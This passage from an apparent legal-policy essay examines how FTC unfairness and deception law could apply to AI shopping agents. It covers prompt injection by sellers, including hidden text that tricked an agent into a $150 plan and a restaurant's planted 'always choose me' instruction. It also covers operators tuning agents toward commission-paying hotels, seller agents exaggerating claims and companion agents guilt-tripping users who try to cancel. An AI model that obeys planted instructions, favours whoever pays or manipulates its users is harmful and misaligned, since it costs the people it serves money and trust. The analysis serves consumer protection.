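Herrine objects to measuring benefits by what people would pay, as economists usually do, because this favours wealthy consumers and needs that are easy to price. A rich customer may pay $5 to avoid a prompt that a poorer one needs badly. He argues that the statute does not require a full calculation in dollars. A 1993 Senate report, written while Congress was working on the present text, acknowledged that such a calculation would often be unnecessary or impossible. Even James Miller, who brought the consumer sovereignty approach to the FTC, said that the calculation could not be done in full.

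In Herrine's version, the agency would still weigh financial benefits against financial harms, but it would count a loss more heavily when it falls on people who can least afford it. It would give priority to children, people with disabilities and people with few options. Where something other than money is at stake, it would have to give reasons grounded in established public policy. Some practices would need no balancing, because lawmakers have already decided that their benefits do not count. Herrine includes deception and discrimination among these.

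The invented example shows why the objection matters. At an error rate of 0.1%, the universal step fails the efficiency test by $3,800 a month. Without the step, a thousand people lose $40 each so that a million can save five seconds each. If the thousand are a random sample who will be in the unharmed majority next month, most users would probably accept the trade. If they are mainly older people whose instructions the agent tends to misread, or people for whom a $40 charge means an overdraft fee and a late rent payment, the average hides considerable harm.

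Herrine's approach makes it harder for a company to know whether it is complying, because nobody can tell in advance how much extra weight the FTC will give a poor customer's $40 loss. Courts may also hesitate to accept it, because public policy cannot be the primary basis for a finding of unfairness. The FTC can address much of his concern by measuring losses properly, without special weights. The overdraft fee and the late rent charge are part of the injury, and an operator's records would often show whether the same people keep losing money. If they do, a confirmation step for those users alone would not burden the others.

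## Manipulation of the agent and by the agent

Sometimes someone else profits from an agent's mistake. In the language course case, invisible text on the seller's page led an agent to buy a $150 annual plan instead of one month at $15. In the hotel case, a travel app's operator tuned its agent to favour a chain that paid it commission, which cost the user $120. The course seller interfered with someone else's agent, while the travel app's operator biased its own, so the FTC would have to look for different evidence in each case and might need different legal theories.

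### Dark patterns on real websites

Agents fall for manipulative website designs, known as dark patterns, about as often as people do. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *SusBench*, used code to insert dark patterns into 55 real consumer websites during shopping sessions. Some patterns preselected a paid extra, some used double negatives on buttons, and some showed a fee only to shoppers who clicked on a line of text. The benchmark has 313 tasks and nine kinds of pattern. The researchers gave tasks to 29 people and to five agents, which ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (in two versions). Twenty-five of the people thought the patterns came from the websites themselves.

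People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Results varied much more between kinds of pattern, as the share avoided shows:

| Dark pattern | People | Agents, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt-inducing wording | 85% | 83–97% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86% | 66–100% |
| Advertisement disguised as a button | 60% | 45–84% |
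| Confusing wording | 47% | 34–52% |
| Option selected in advance | 44% | 13–37% |
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–15% |

The human participants were aged 18 to 37, well educated and used to shopping online, so the general public might do worse. The OpenAI agent might have done better with a real user, because it often stopped to ask permission, and the researchers' program always replied yes.

Some of the agents' failures came from how their makers built them. Three of the agents used software that drew boxes around the clickable parts of a page. On the Starbucks site, the box around a fake checkout button left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. Two of those three agents avoided fewer than half of the disguised advertisements, while the agents that looked only at a picture of the page avoided 84%. If a seller properly labels an advertisement for human shoppers and an agent's software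 drops the label, the operator looks more at fault than the seller.

### Pages on which every fact is true

Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, measured whether agents buy the right product. They built nine simulated marketplaces modelled on real ones, including markets for lodging, groceries and second-hand goods. Most tasks offered about 70 products, of which exactly one met all the user's requirements and was best on every preference. The agents shopped in a plain version of each market and in a version with eight common sales techniques, including sponsored slots, rankings that favoured chosen products, low-stock notices and prices that left out a required extra until the agent opened the product's page. The products and prices were the same in both versions, and every fact the agent needed was accurate and available before it paid.

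Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts without the sales techniques and 17.3% with them. The most robust model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. On the general shopping site, sponsored slots alone, which changed what the agent saw first, cut its success from 100% to 63.3%. Low-stock and popularity notices alone, which pressed it to buy, cut its success only to 98.3%.

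More reasoning helped a great deal in small markets, where GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 51.7% to 90.0% with all eight techniques on. It did not help in a market with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. There, the model found the best product in 90% of attempts without the techniques but in none of 50 attempts with them, stopping at the first page every time.

The study didn't test human shoppers. Few people would read 88 pages either, though many would sort by price. The researchers also chose the favoured products at random and turned on all eight techniques together, so the 17.3% comes from a stress test and doesn't estimate how often agents fail on real sites. The agents failed without anybody lying to them, which matters more for the legal question.

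### Planted instructions

The language course seller did lie, though only to software. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested that kind of trick in a simulated market where agents acted for both sides. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers looked for meals from 300 restaurants, asked the restaurants' agents about menus and prices, and paid. Some restaurants made up awards or reviews, or warned of food poisoning at their rivals. Others planted instructions in their text. One, for example, falsely marked the end of its description and then told customers' agents always to choose it. Customers' agents running on GPT-4o and on two small open models sent all their payments to restaurants that planted such instructions, while agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

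Even without manipulation, the agents were poor at comparing offers. All the models tended to take the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. When the researchers showed the customers' agents 100 restaurants instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 had been the best at resisting lies, so an operator could not treat one good test result as proof that its agent is safe to shop with.

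Planted text also influences assistants outside simulations. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) cites earlier research in which specially written pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its rivals'. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended all of those sellers' products less often. That finding would make it hard for a seller to argue that planted text benefits competition.

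### Whether a page can deceive software

Deception requires conduct likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, but white-on-white text would not mislead shoppers who looked at the page, because they could not see it. The seller of the language course would add that the user had no belief about the annual plan before it charged her and made no decision that the text could have affected.

The FTC could fairly respond that corrupting a consumer's agent misleads the consumer, if software is only an instrument of the person who uses it, as the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats it. A grocer who hides a magnet under a customer's own scales also cheats her, even if she never looks at the scales. The consumer held a material false belief, since she thought her agent was buying one month. The ban on deception covers practices as well as claims, so the FTC would not need to find a false statement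 that she had read.

Still, to accept the argument, a court would have to extend a standard that courts have built around what a person would understand. The argument is weakest where a page gives people the right information and only software makes a mistake. If the visible part of the page lists "$15 a month" and "$150 a year" in large type, the seller could present a survey showing that 98% of human visitors understood it.

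The argument is easier to make when a dark pattern also fools people. Shoppers in SusBench missed more than half of the options preselected by websites. The FTC could prove that such a page is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and pointing out that the visitor was an agent would do little to help the seller.

### How unfairness covers the gap

The unfairness test does not require deciding who believed what. The user of the language course lost $135 more than she meant to spend, and the seller refused a refund. If the same text had the same effect on 2,000 agents, their users lost $270,000. They could not have avoided the loss by reading the page, which looked normal to them. A false statement about what a customer has requested does not benefit consumers or competition.

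The FTC should object to the falsehood, not to hidden text in general. Web designers often add text that only software reads, such as picture descriptions for blind people's screen readers. A rule against all hidden text would hurt the people who depend on these descriptions.

The seller might blame the operator for releasing an agent that obeys strangers. That defence is weak, because text that only software can read had no purpose except to influence software, so its effect was predictable. The FTC need not prove that anyone intended the harm, which may matter more as sellers hand their marketing to their own agents. *Toolflation* (2026) reports experiments in which seller agents, told only to compete for buyers of online software tools, exaggerated what the tools could do. With one model, the claims went so far beyond the evidence that buyers ended up choosing by position in the list.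 A seller whose agent wrote the false line about the annual plan could truthfully say that no employee had thought of it, but the page would still belong to the seller.

Under the Neovi ruling, the FTC could sue both the seller and the operator. It would charge the operator with giving an agent the power to pay without protecting it from a trick that researchers had described publicly. Wyndham shows that the criminals' part in a loss does not excuse the company whose weak security let them in.

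How much protection the FTC could demand depends on what works. CAVEAT tested an add-on that made the agent write down the user's request before it saw any seller's page, and check its evidence before buying. On the 88-page market, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from zero to 80%. On the smaller shopping site, it raised a weaker model's rate from 11.7% to 66.7%, but runs took 2.6 times as long. CAVEAT did not test the add-on against planted instructions. Still, a written record of "one month, about $15" would give an agent, or a simple program checking its orders, a good reason to stop at $150. An operator that had complaints on file and no such check would have a weak defense. If the operator had a sensible check and a new kind of trick got past it, the seller alone should answer for the loss.

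A company does not act unfairly by buying a clearly labelled sponsored slot, even if an agent looks at no other offers. Any claim would then be against the operator, and it would be a deception claim if the operator had advertised that its agent finds the best price.

### The Amazon Prime order

The leading recent ruling on dark patterns relies mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) rather than Section 5. In September 2025, Judge John Chun of the federal court in Seattle ruled on the FTC's claims, brought under both statutes, that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. ROSCA, a 2010 law, covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement, as with subscriptions that renew automatically. It requires the seller to disclose the terms clearly before obtaining billing details, get the customer's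 express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

At one step of checkout, a shopper could join Prime by pressing an orange button offering free same-day delivery. To continue without joining, she had to find a link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery." One internal document described unintended enrolment as "an unspoken cancer." A member who wanted to cancel online had to confirm it on three pages in a row, in a process that Amazon staff called Iliad.

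Chun held that ROSCA applied to Prime and that Amazon had broken it by taking billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. He left it to a jury to decide whether the disclosures were clear, whether customers had consented and whether cancelling was simple, because both sides had real evidence. The FTC had surveys and internal documents, while Amazon had experts who said that shoppers were familiar with such designs and understood them. Calling the pages dark patterns did not resolve these questions. He also ruled that two executives would be personally liable if the FTC proved its case, since they had authority over Prime and had received repeated reports of the problems.

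The order rested almost entirely on ROSCA. Amazon argued that the FTC Act claim would fail without the ROSCA claim. Chun agreed, analysed the two together and never went through the three parts of the unfairness test. Eight days later Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds, so no jury decided the open questions. The ruling does not bind other judges.

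ROSCA could still help the language course user if her annual plan renews automatically. She had consented to one month, so the seller would struggle to show her express informed consent to a year. The seller could reply that her agent had accepted the plan for her. The statute does not specify whether a "consumer" can give informed consent through software that a seller has just misled, but a judge who read it literally would probably hold that she cannot. ROSCA does not cover a single payment, so the FTC would have to rely on Section 5 if a similar trick sold her an expensive dictionary.

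The order also raises a question about the timing of disclosure. Agents often carry stored card details from shop to shop, and Chun read ROSCA to mean that a seller already holding a customer's card must disclose the terms before the customer chooses to use it. A seller that shows the terms to an agent that never passes them on may not have disclosed them to the consumer.

### An agent that favours whoever pays

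The travel app manipulated its own user, as the language course seller manipulated a stranger's agent, but it hardly needed hidden text. An operator controls its agent's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites an experiment showing that an agent's treatment of sponsored listings depends on whom the system prompt says the agent serves. The FTC would therefore ask first for the system prompt and the commission contract.

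The FTC has already proposed a theory that fits this case, based on deception, in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), announced on 1 July. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the proposal's central claim, that companies are likely to deceive when they steer outputs "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users" without adequate disclaimers. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC reasons that marketing an AI system as a problem-solver amounts to a promise to pursue the user's goals. The agency also cites data suggesting that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them.

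The FTC was mainly concerned with politics. In its announcement (2026), it referred to companies that distort outputs for undisclosed "ideological objectives" and suggested that federal law overrides state laws such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act where they conflict with it. The proposal followed a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs." Both commissioners voted to publish it, and comments closed on 31 July. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

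Most of the criticism concerns this political side. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) filed joint comments. *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other groups, asks the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that the FTC is wrong to treat removing bias from a system as making it less accurate and as deceiving its users. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the campaign against children's advertising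 that nearly wrecked the agency in the 1970s.

The law firm ZwillGen makes the most technical objection. Its *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Developers shape a model's answers at every stage, so there is no untouched, accurate version that a company could steer the model away from.

These objections are strong when the subject is politics but much weaker against a hidden commission. The FTC would need to show that the operator took money to favour one chain, that users did not know, and that the arrangement changed what the agent recommended. It would not have to decide which hotel is best. An order to disclose the payment would also be easier to defend under the First Amendment. Chun rejected Amazon's claim that ROSCA restricts truthful speech, reasoning that the statute regulates how companies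 sell and burdens speech only incidentally.

Disclosure can cure deception under the proposal, but it would have to be specific. In the proposal's introduction, the FTC asks companies to make clear that they are prioritising objectives other than those consumers requested or would expect. A notice above the list saying "Hotels that pay us appear first, even if they cost more" would probably be enough, but "We may earn a commission" on a help page probably would not. Lawmakers could go further and impose a duty of loyalty, which would require the operator to put the user's interests first.

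### The hotel case without a promise

If a court found that the travel app had promised nothing about its recommendations, the FTC would have to rely on unfairness instead, and each part of the test would be harder to meet than in the language course case.

Injury is difficult to show because users lose money only in comparison with booking another hotel, and the loss may be small. If the commission arrangement adds an average of $4 a night to a $200 room, nobody would notice it on one bill. Across 500,000 three-night bookings a year, it would cost users $6 million, nearly as much as Orkin's customers lost.

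The FTC could look for such a loss by running each request with and without the commission, but a $4 gap is hard to distinguish from ordinary price differences. If the difference between the two runs typically varies by about $60 a night, the agency would need around 1,800 pairs of requests for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of $4. This test would be cheap for a federal agency and much cheaper for the operator, which should have run it first. The FTC would also need independent raters to check that the favoured rooms were not simply better.

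Buecheler and colleagues offer another measure. They showed models two matched products, added a sales line to one and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials with seven models on headphones and coffee machines. At equal prices, six kinds of sales line each led the models to choose the product at least 95% of the time. But the price increase that cancelled their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or $3.20 to $42.80 on a $200 pair of headphones. The same method could show how much more a commission-paying hotel can charge before the agent stops recommending it. It would not prove what any particular user lost, because that depends on what the hotels actually charged.

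It is hard to decide whether the user could have avoided the harm, because he confirmed the booking. The operator would say he saw the price and could have searched for cheaper rooms. But he didn't see the commission, and the agent's remark about mixed reviews at the place next door gave him a reason not to look. If more than 90% of answers go unchecked, as the FTC's data suggest, the operator could hardly say it expected him to check. A plain notice above the list that the ranking is for sale would change this, since the user could then look elsewhere in a minute.

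The operator's best argument on benefits is that commissions keep the app free, which is a real gain if the alternative is a $10 monthly fee. Under Commissioner Ohlhausen's approach in the Apple case, however, only the benefits of hiding the commission count, and users get none. The operator might earn less once people knew about the commission, and could argue that it would then have to charge for the app, but it would need evidence, such as bookings before and after a trial notice.

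### Persuasion, pressure and reliance

A seller or an agent that persuades someone to buy has not necessarily manipulated them. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" may be useful information if it is true. Buecheler and colleagues also tested statements that carried no extra information, such as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." The two mean the same thing, but the wording changed the models' choices and supported one of the largest price premiums in the study. Shops have long used favourable wording, and its effect on an agent's choice does not make it unlawful.

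An advantage of the unfairness test here is that the FTC can apply it without defining manipulation. Honest emphasis rarely causes a loss that people cannot avoid, because they can see it and discount it. Manipulation is harder to distinguish from honest emphasis when an agent has detailed information about its user. A travel app that has learned that a customer books faster when anxious could tell him that two rooms are left whenever doing so would stop him from comparing options. Each message would be true and each loss small. The FTC would need the operator's own data to show that the agent chose the timing because it worked.

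The unfairness test is even harder to apply to emotional reliance. Suppose a lonely man pays $15 a month for a companion agent. When he tries to cancel, it tells him how much it will miss him, and he stays for three more months. He loses $45, and his distress ordinarily would not count as injury. The operator would say that he knew he was talking to software and could have tried again to cancel. SusBench gives this argument some support, since participants avoided 85% of the designs that tried to shame them. But those designs came from shopping sites that meant little to the participants. The 1980 policy statement's example of fraudulent cancer cures also suggests that a seller who exploits a weakness cannot expect customers to resist as they ordinarily would.

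The benefits of companionship may be large for him, and a court should not dismiss them. But they do not depend on the pleading when he tries to leave, so the FTC should challenge the exit messages rather than the friendship. Guo and colleagues cite research on chatbots that guilt-trip their users, so the example is plausible.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how their companion chatbots work, how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' attention. The orders were issued under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act and do not allege that anyone broke the law. The most useful answers would be the results of the companies' own experiments. If a company showed its farewell message to a random half of departing users, it knows how many stayed because of the message. It can also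 see how many of them hardly used the service afterwards, which is the kind of evidence the FTC offered about people who tried and failed to cancel Prime.

For planted instructions, the decisive evidence is simpler to collect. An operator's logs should record the text its agent read and what the agent did next, and the FTC can run the agent on the same page without the hidden line to see whether it acts differently. The seller's sales records would also help, since the seller would have to explain a large gap between human and agent purchases, such as 4% of human visitors buying the annual plan and 60% of agents.

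## What an order could require and what other rules could add

If the FTC wins an unfairness case, it gets an order that requires the company to stop certain practices and sometimes to adopt others in their place. A court may find the order too vague to enforce, and since 2021 the FTC has had to take a slower route to get consumers their money back.

### An order to be reasonable

An employee of LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer. In 2008 a security firm found a LabMD billing file with personal details of about 9,300 people on LimeWire's network. The FTC ruled in 2016 that the laboratory's data security was unfair, and ordered it to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information and to have outsiders assess the programme for 20 years.

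In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit assumed that LabMD's careless security was an unfair practice but still threw out the FTC's order. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a free-enterprise advocacy group, quotes the court's objection that the order contained no prohibitions and held LabMD to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The law firm Hunton notes that the court wanted prohibitions "stated with clarity and precision". A court can punish a company for breaking an order only on clear and convincing evidence. Suppose LabMD had not bought a particular monitoring tool. The FTC's expert would say that any reasonable programme includes one, LabMD's expert would disagree, and the order would not settle the dispute. A judge who sided with the FTC would be adding a requirement to the order and punishing LabMD for not having met it.

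The ruling binds only the federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so an operator with customers nationwide could bring its challenge in the court that issued the ruling. Boshell, in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of “Reasonable Security”*, thinks the decision also casts doubt on existing consent orders. That risk is smaller in practice because companies seldom challenge orders they have agreed to. The FTC still responded to the ruling by naming specific safeguards in its later data security orders, such as staff training, access controls and encryption.

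An order telling an operator to run its agents "safely", or with "appropriate human oversight", would repeat the LabMD mistake.

### An order about agents

In the pump case, the operator had left the approval setting off despite thousands of complaints. The table outlines an order with specific requirements for this operator. The figures are illustrative, and the FTC would need evidence from the operator's records to set them.

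| Subject | What the order would require | What could make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No charge over $50, or over $100 in total in a day, until the user approves the item, seller and full price | Agents that users only talk to, with no screen |
| Standing instructions | Repeat purchases without approval only if the user has set the goods, a price limit and a frequency | Agents that predict what a household needs |
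| Spending limits | Payment software that the agent cannot alter must enforce these amounts | New ways of paying |
| Logs | For three years, keep the user's request, the pages the agent read, its actions, any approval and the model version | Several companies' agents sharing one task |
| Reversal | Report every unapproved charge to the user within a day, and refund it with return costs if she objects within 30 days | Little |
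| Testing | Before each new model goes live, run 3,000 price questions without a purchase | Agents that recognise a test |

The FTC could check each line against a record. The daily total is there because Amazon's $20 password threshold did not limit smaller charges. Limits belong in the payment software because an agent may break a written instruction, as the agent at PocketOS did. For an agent that edits files, the reversal clause could require the operator to keep, for 30 days, a recoverable copy of anything the agent deletes.

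The testing clause is hard to write both precisely and well. An agent that makes no purchases in 3,000 price questions very probably makes them less than once in 1,000. But even an agent that makes one once in 10,000 questions would make at least one purchase in about a quarter of such tests. The order should therefore require a larger test after a failure rather than impose an automatic ban.

Some of these clauses would soon be out of date. OpenAI released Operator, the agent that bought the unwanted eggs, in January 2025 and had moved its functions into another product by July, so an order describing Operator's confirmation screens would have needed rewriting within months. Clauses about screens and tests would probably last a year or two. A spending cap or a duty to refund could last much longer, because it requires a result and lets the company choose the design.

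FTC orders commonly run for 20 years. Senator Ted Cruz complained about their length at a Senate hearing in April 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026). A company can ask the FTC to change an order when circumstances change, but the agency has 120 days to answer, and a developer could release another model in that time. Orders covering agents would work better if they lasted five years and their technical clauses expired after two unless the FTC renewed them. If the FTC could rewrite those clauses whenever it liked, the company would again not know what it had to do.

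An operator that violates the order faces a maximum civil penalty of a little over $50,000 per violation, so 100 unapproved charges could in theory cost it more than $5 million. An operator that fixes its agent early may avoid an order, as Amazon avoided an injunction over in-app purchases.

### Getting the money back

For decades the FTC sued companies directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act and asked the judge to order refunds as well as an injunction. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes this as the agency's main way of recovering money for first-time violations. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), holding unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorise refunds or the surrender of profits. The case concerned Scott Tucker's payday loan business,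 which faced an award of $1.27 billion, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The remaining general route is through Sections 5 and 19 of the Act. The FTC must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceedings, as Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains. It must then sue in court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". The first step can take years. In the LabMD case, the FTC filed its complaint in August 2013 and lost the appeal in June 2018, before it could have started a Section 19 suit.

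In agent cases, the words "dishonest or fraudulent" may be a bigger obstacle than the delay. Section 45(n) has no intent element, so a careless default can be unfair, but to recover money the FTC would have to show something close to bad faith. The pump operator was probably only careless when it launched the app with approval switched off, so users who lost money in the first months might get nothing. The FTC could fairly call the operator's conduct dishonest once the operator had read thousands of complaints and kept charging people.

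Other statutes avoid this obstacle. A breach of ROSCA, the law on automatically renewing subscriptions, counts as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency can go straight to court for refunds, and for penalties if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law. This made the $2.5 billion settlement in the Amazon Prime case possible. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which bans getting people's financial details by false statements, gives the FTC similar powers against a fake shopping agent that collects card numbers. Neither law fits the pump, which was a single purchase by a genuine agent. For this kind of harm, the FTC may be able to prove an unfair practice but have no quick way to get people their money back.

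The FTC could write a rule barring operators from letting agents charge users without approval, with the same remedies as ROSCA. The rulemaking procedure is slow, and courts have overturned recent attempts. In February 2026 the agency formally removed rule changes that courts had struck down, including a new version of its rule on recurring subscriptions. It said it was focused on enforcing existing laws and promised to keep any new rules narrow.

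Congress could also restore the old power. Senator Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill to do this, S. 4311, after the April hearing. Kelley Drye reports that both sitting commissioners want the change. Commissioner Mark Meador cited a case about intimate images distributed without consent, in which the FTC stopped the conduct but could not obtain millions of dollars for the victims. The bill would help the pump user more than any new definition of unfairness would. However, a company might have to refund years of revenue for a practice that nobody had told it was unlawful.

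### What operators could have known

Companies are entitled to fair notice, meaning a reasonable chance to learn what the law forbids before they are punished. Wyndham argued that it lacked fair notice about data security, and lost partly because it could have read the FTC's 2007 guide for businesses and earlier complaints against other companies. An operator of agents has less guidance to consult. The Amazon ruling covers charges without consent, and the Rite Aid order covers testing an automated system, but neither specifies when a shopping agent must stop and ask. The operator could also argue that the FTC signalled it would be slower to blame AI products when it set aside the Rytr order in 2025.

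That argument is reasonable for the first few weeks of a new product, but it becomes much weaker as complaints arrive. A company doesn't need official guidance to know that people dislike paying for things they did not order, and it can learn from the complaints what is going wrong and roughly how often.

How much notice is fair also depends on the remedy. An order that governs only future conduct itself provides notice. A fine for past conduct requires more notice beforehand, and the FTC Act reflects this by generally sparing first offenders from fines. The burden of that leniency falls on customers who lose money before the first order.

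After the FTC wins a contested order, it can send the decision to other companies across an industry, and any that knowingly engage in the prohibited conduct risk civil penalties. A consent order, which settles a case, does not have this effect. One fully argued case against a careless operator would therefore protect users of other agents more than several consent orders would.

Zweifel-Keegan thinks FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has already created a de facto federal standard by insisting that audit trails show what happened. On this view, companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what the agent was permitted to do and what limits applied. Ferguson's conference remark cannot impose a legal duty, so "standard" is too strong. Keeping such logs is still good advice, because an operator without them would struggle to prove that a user agreed to anything.

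### Taking advantage of reliance

Federal financial law bans "abusive" practices whether or not the consumer could have avoided the harm. Under 12 U.S.C. 5531(d), a practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand the terms of a financial product. A practice is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding, her inability to protect her own interests, or her reasonable reliance on the company to act in those interests. The definition does not require substantial injury or a weighing of benefits, although the word "unreasonable" allows some weighing.

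The part about reliance fits agents well. An operator invites people to hand over a task and stop watching, but its defense under the unfairness test is that they should have watched. Under the abusive standard, their reliance on the operator would help them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took a similar view of comparison websites in 2024, warning that a site may act abusively if it steers people to financial products that pay it more. The bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025 along with dozens of other documents, but the statute is unchanged.

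The standard's main limit is that it applies only to companies that provide consumer financial products or services. Booking a hotel is not a financial service, but storing card details and sending payments to other merchants may be. A shopping agent that pays could therefore fall within the law, while one that only recommends would not. The case against the travel app that favours a hotel chain would be fairly easy if the app were recommending loans instead. State attorneys general can also enforce the federal standard. A New York law that took effect in 2026 goes further by banning abusive practices in business generally, including taking unreasonable advantage of reliance, though only the state's attorney general can enforce that ban.

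If an abusive standard covered all commerce, the fact that the user saw and confirmed the price would no longer be an obstacle in the hotel booking case. The standard would not help the patient whose appointment another person's agent cancelled, because he had not relied on the operator. Operators would also be less certain of their obligations than they are under the unfairness test, because judges have decided few cases on what counts as "unreasonable advantage".

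### Duties of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would go further by requiring a company to put its user's interests ahead of its own. Congress encouraged unions as independent help for workers in 1935 and regulated investment advisers in 1940, but consumer law developed around dealings between buyers and sellers and has few rules for someone who claims to be on the buyer's side.

Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, want AI agents to follow the conflict-of-interest rules that agency law applies to human agents. A flight-booking agent would have to find the cheapest flight that met the traveller's criteria, whoever paid the operator a commission. They cite research from the University of Washington and Princeton in which most models steered users to more expensive sponsored products, sometimes at double the price of identical ones. They also report that shoppers who used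 Walmart's assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who did not. The Walmart figure is weaker evidence, because people who already plan to spend more may be more likely to use the assistant.

Owens and Law expect companies to reply that they cannot promise loyalty because they do not fully understand their own models. They answer that this would be a reason not to release the agents. Their answer is persuasive for commissions, since a company knows who pays it and can leave those payments out of the agent's instructions. It is less persuasive for mistakes, because misreading a question is not disloyal, and a rule that treated every error as disloyal would keep useful products off the market. Agency law deals with the pump under a separate duty to stay within the authority the user gave.

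Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) proposes treating both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent as fiduciaries, especially where the stakes are high. Their duty would cover only the task the user had delegated. This limit is sensible because a developer with no direct contract with the user cannot know everything that is good for her. It can still refrain from training a model to favour a paying hotel chain.

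Under a duty of loyalty, the hotel user would not have to show, as the unfairness test requires, that he could not have avoided the higher price or that a $4 difference per night adds up to substantial injury. The duty would also have drawbacks for users. Free apps that rely on commissions might start charging, and agents might become too cautious. Loyal Agents Initiative's *Loyal Agent Evals*, a test of agents against legal duties in 47 scenarios, found a tension between carrying out a task faithfully and staying within its scope. A company that fears liability will probably favor staying within scope and have its agent refuse or ask more often, though people bought an agent to avoid such interruptions.

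### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of his AI AGENT Act in June 2026. He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and it is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee. Its main purpose is to promote competition by requiring online platforms with more than 50 million US customers to give users' chosen agents access on the same terms as the users themselves. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, thinks independent agents could be a counterweight to the platforms by helping people get past dark patterns and find better deals.

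In return, the June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would impose duties on agents. An agent could not act against its user's directions or reasonable expectations, or in a way that would cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records for the user. No contract, terms of service or user consent could waive these duties. The operator would have to register with the FTC and take reasonable measures to make its agents comply.

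This would close the avoidability gap almost completely. The pump order went against the user's directions, so the operator could not argue that she had accepted a warning or failed to find a setting. Breaches would also count as breaches of an FTC rule, so the FTC could seek refunds and penalties without the slow Section 19 route. Each affected user would count as a separate violation. If 4,000 people each paid a $25 return fee, the maximum fine would be about $200 million for a total loss of $100,000. Judges would set a much lower figure after considering the operator's conduct and means, but the threat of the maximum might still keep small companies out of the market.

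The text has weaknesses that its general description does not show. It forbids conduct that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", and defines that agent as software. Software earns no commission, so a hotel chain's payment to the operator does not clearly fall under this clause, though it might breach the user's reasonable expectations. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's summary, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the draft would allow affiliate links as long as the agent does not put its own interests before the consumer's. The travel app's operator would no doubt claim to have met that condition.

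The ban on foreseeable harm is too broad if judges take it literally, because every operator can foresee that its agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing. The requirement of "reasonable measures" narrows the ban, but the draft also attributes any pattern of violations to the operator, without saying whether good precautions are a defence. Users cannot waive the duties, so a person who knowingly wants a fast, risky agent may be unable to find one. Limiting the ban to harm that the operator could have prevented at reasonable cost would solve most of these problems and restore some of the unfairness test's weighing of harms against benefits.

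Outsiders gain very little because the duties are owed to the user. The patient who lost his appointment would have no more protection than before. Under the draft, a group of agencies would be asked to develop proposals on harm to "businesses and the Government" from agents' fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes. That wording covers the clinic, which is a business, but not the patient.

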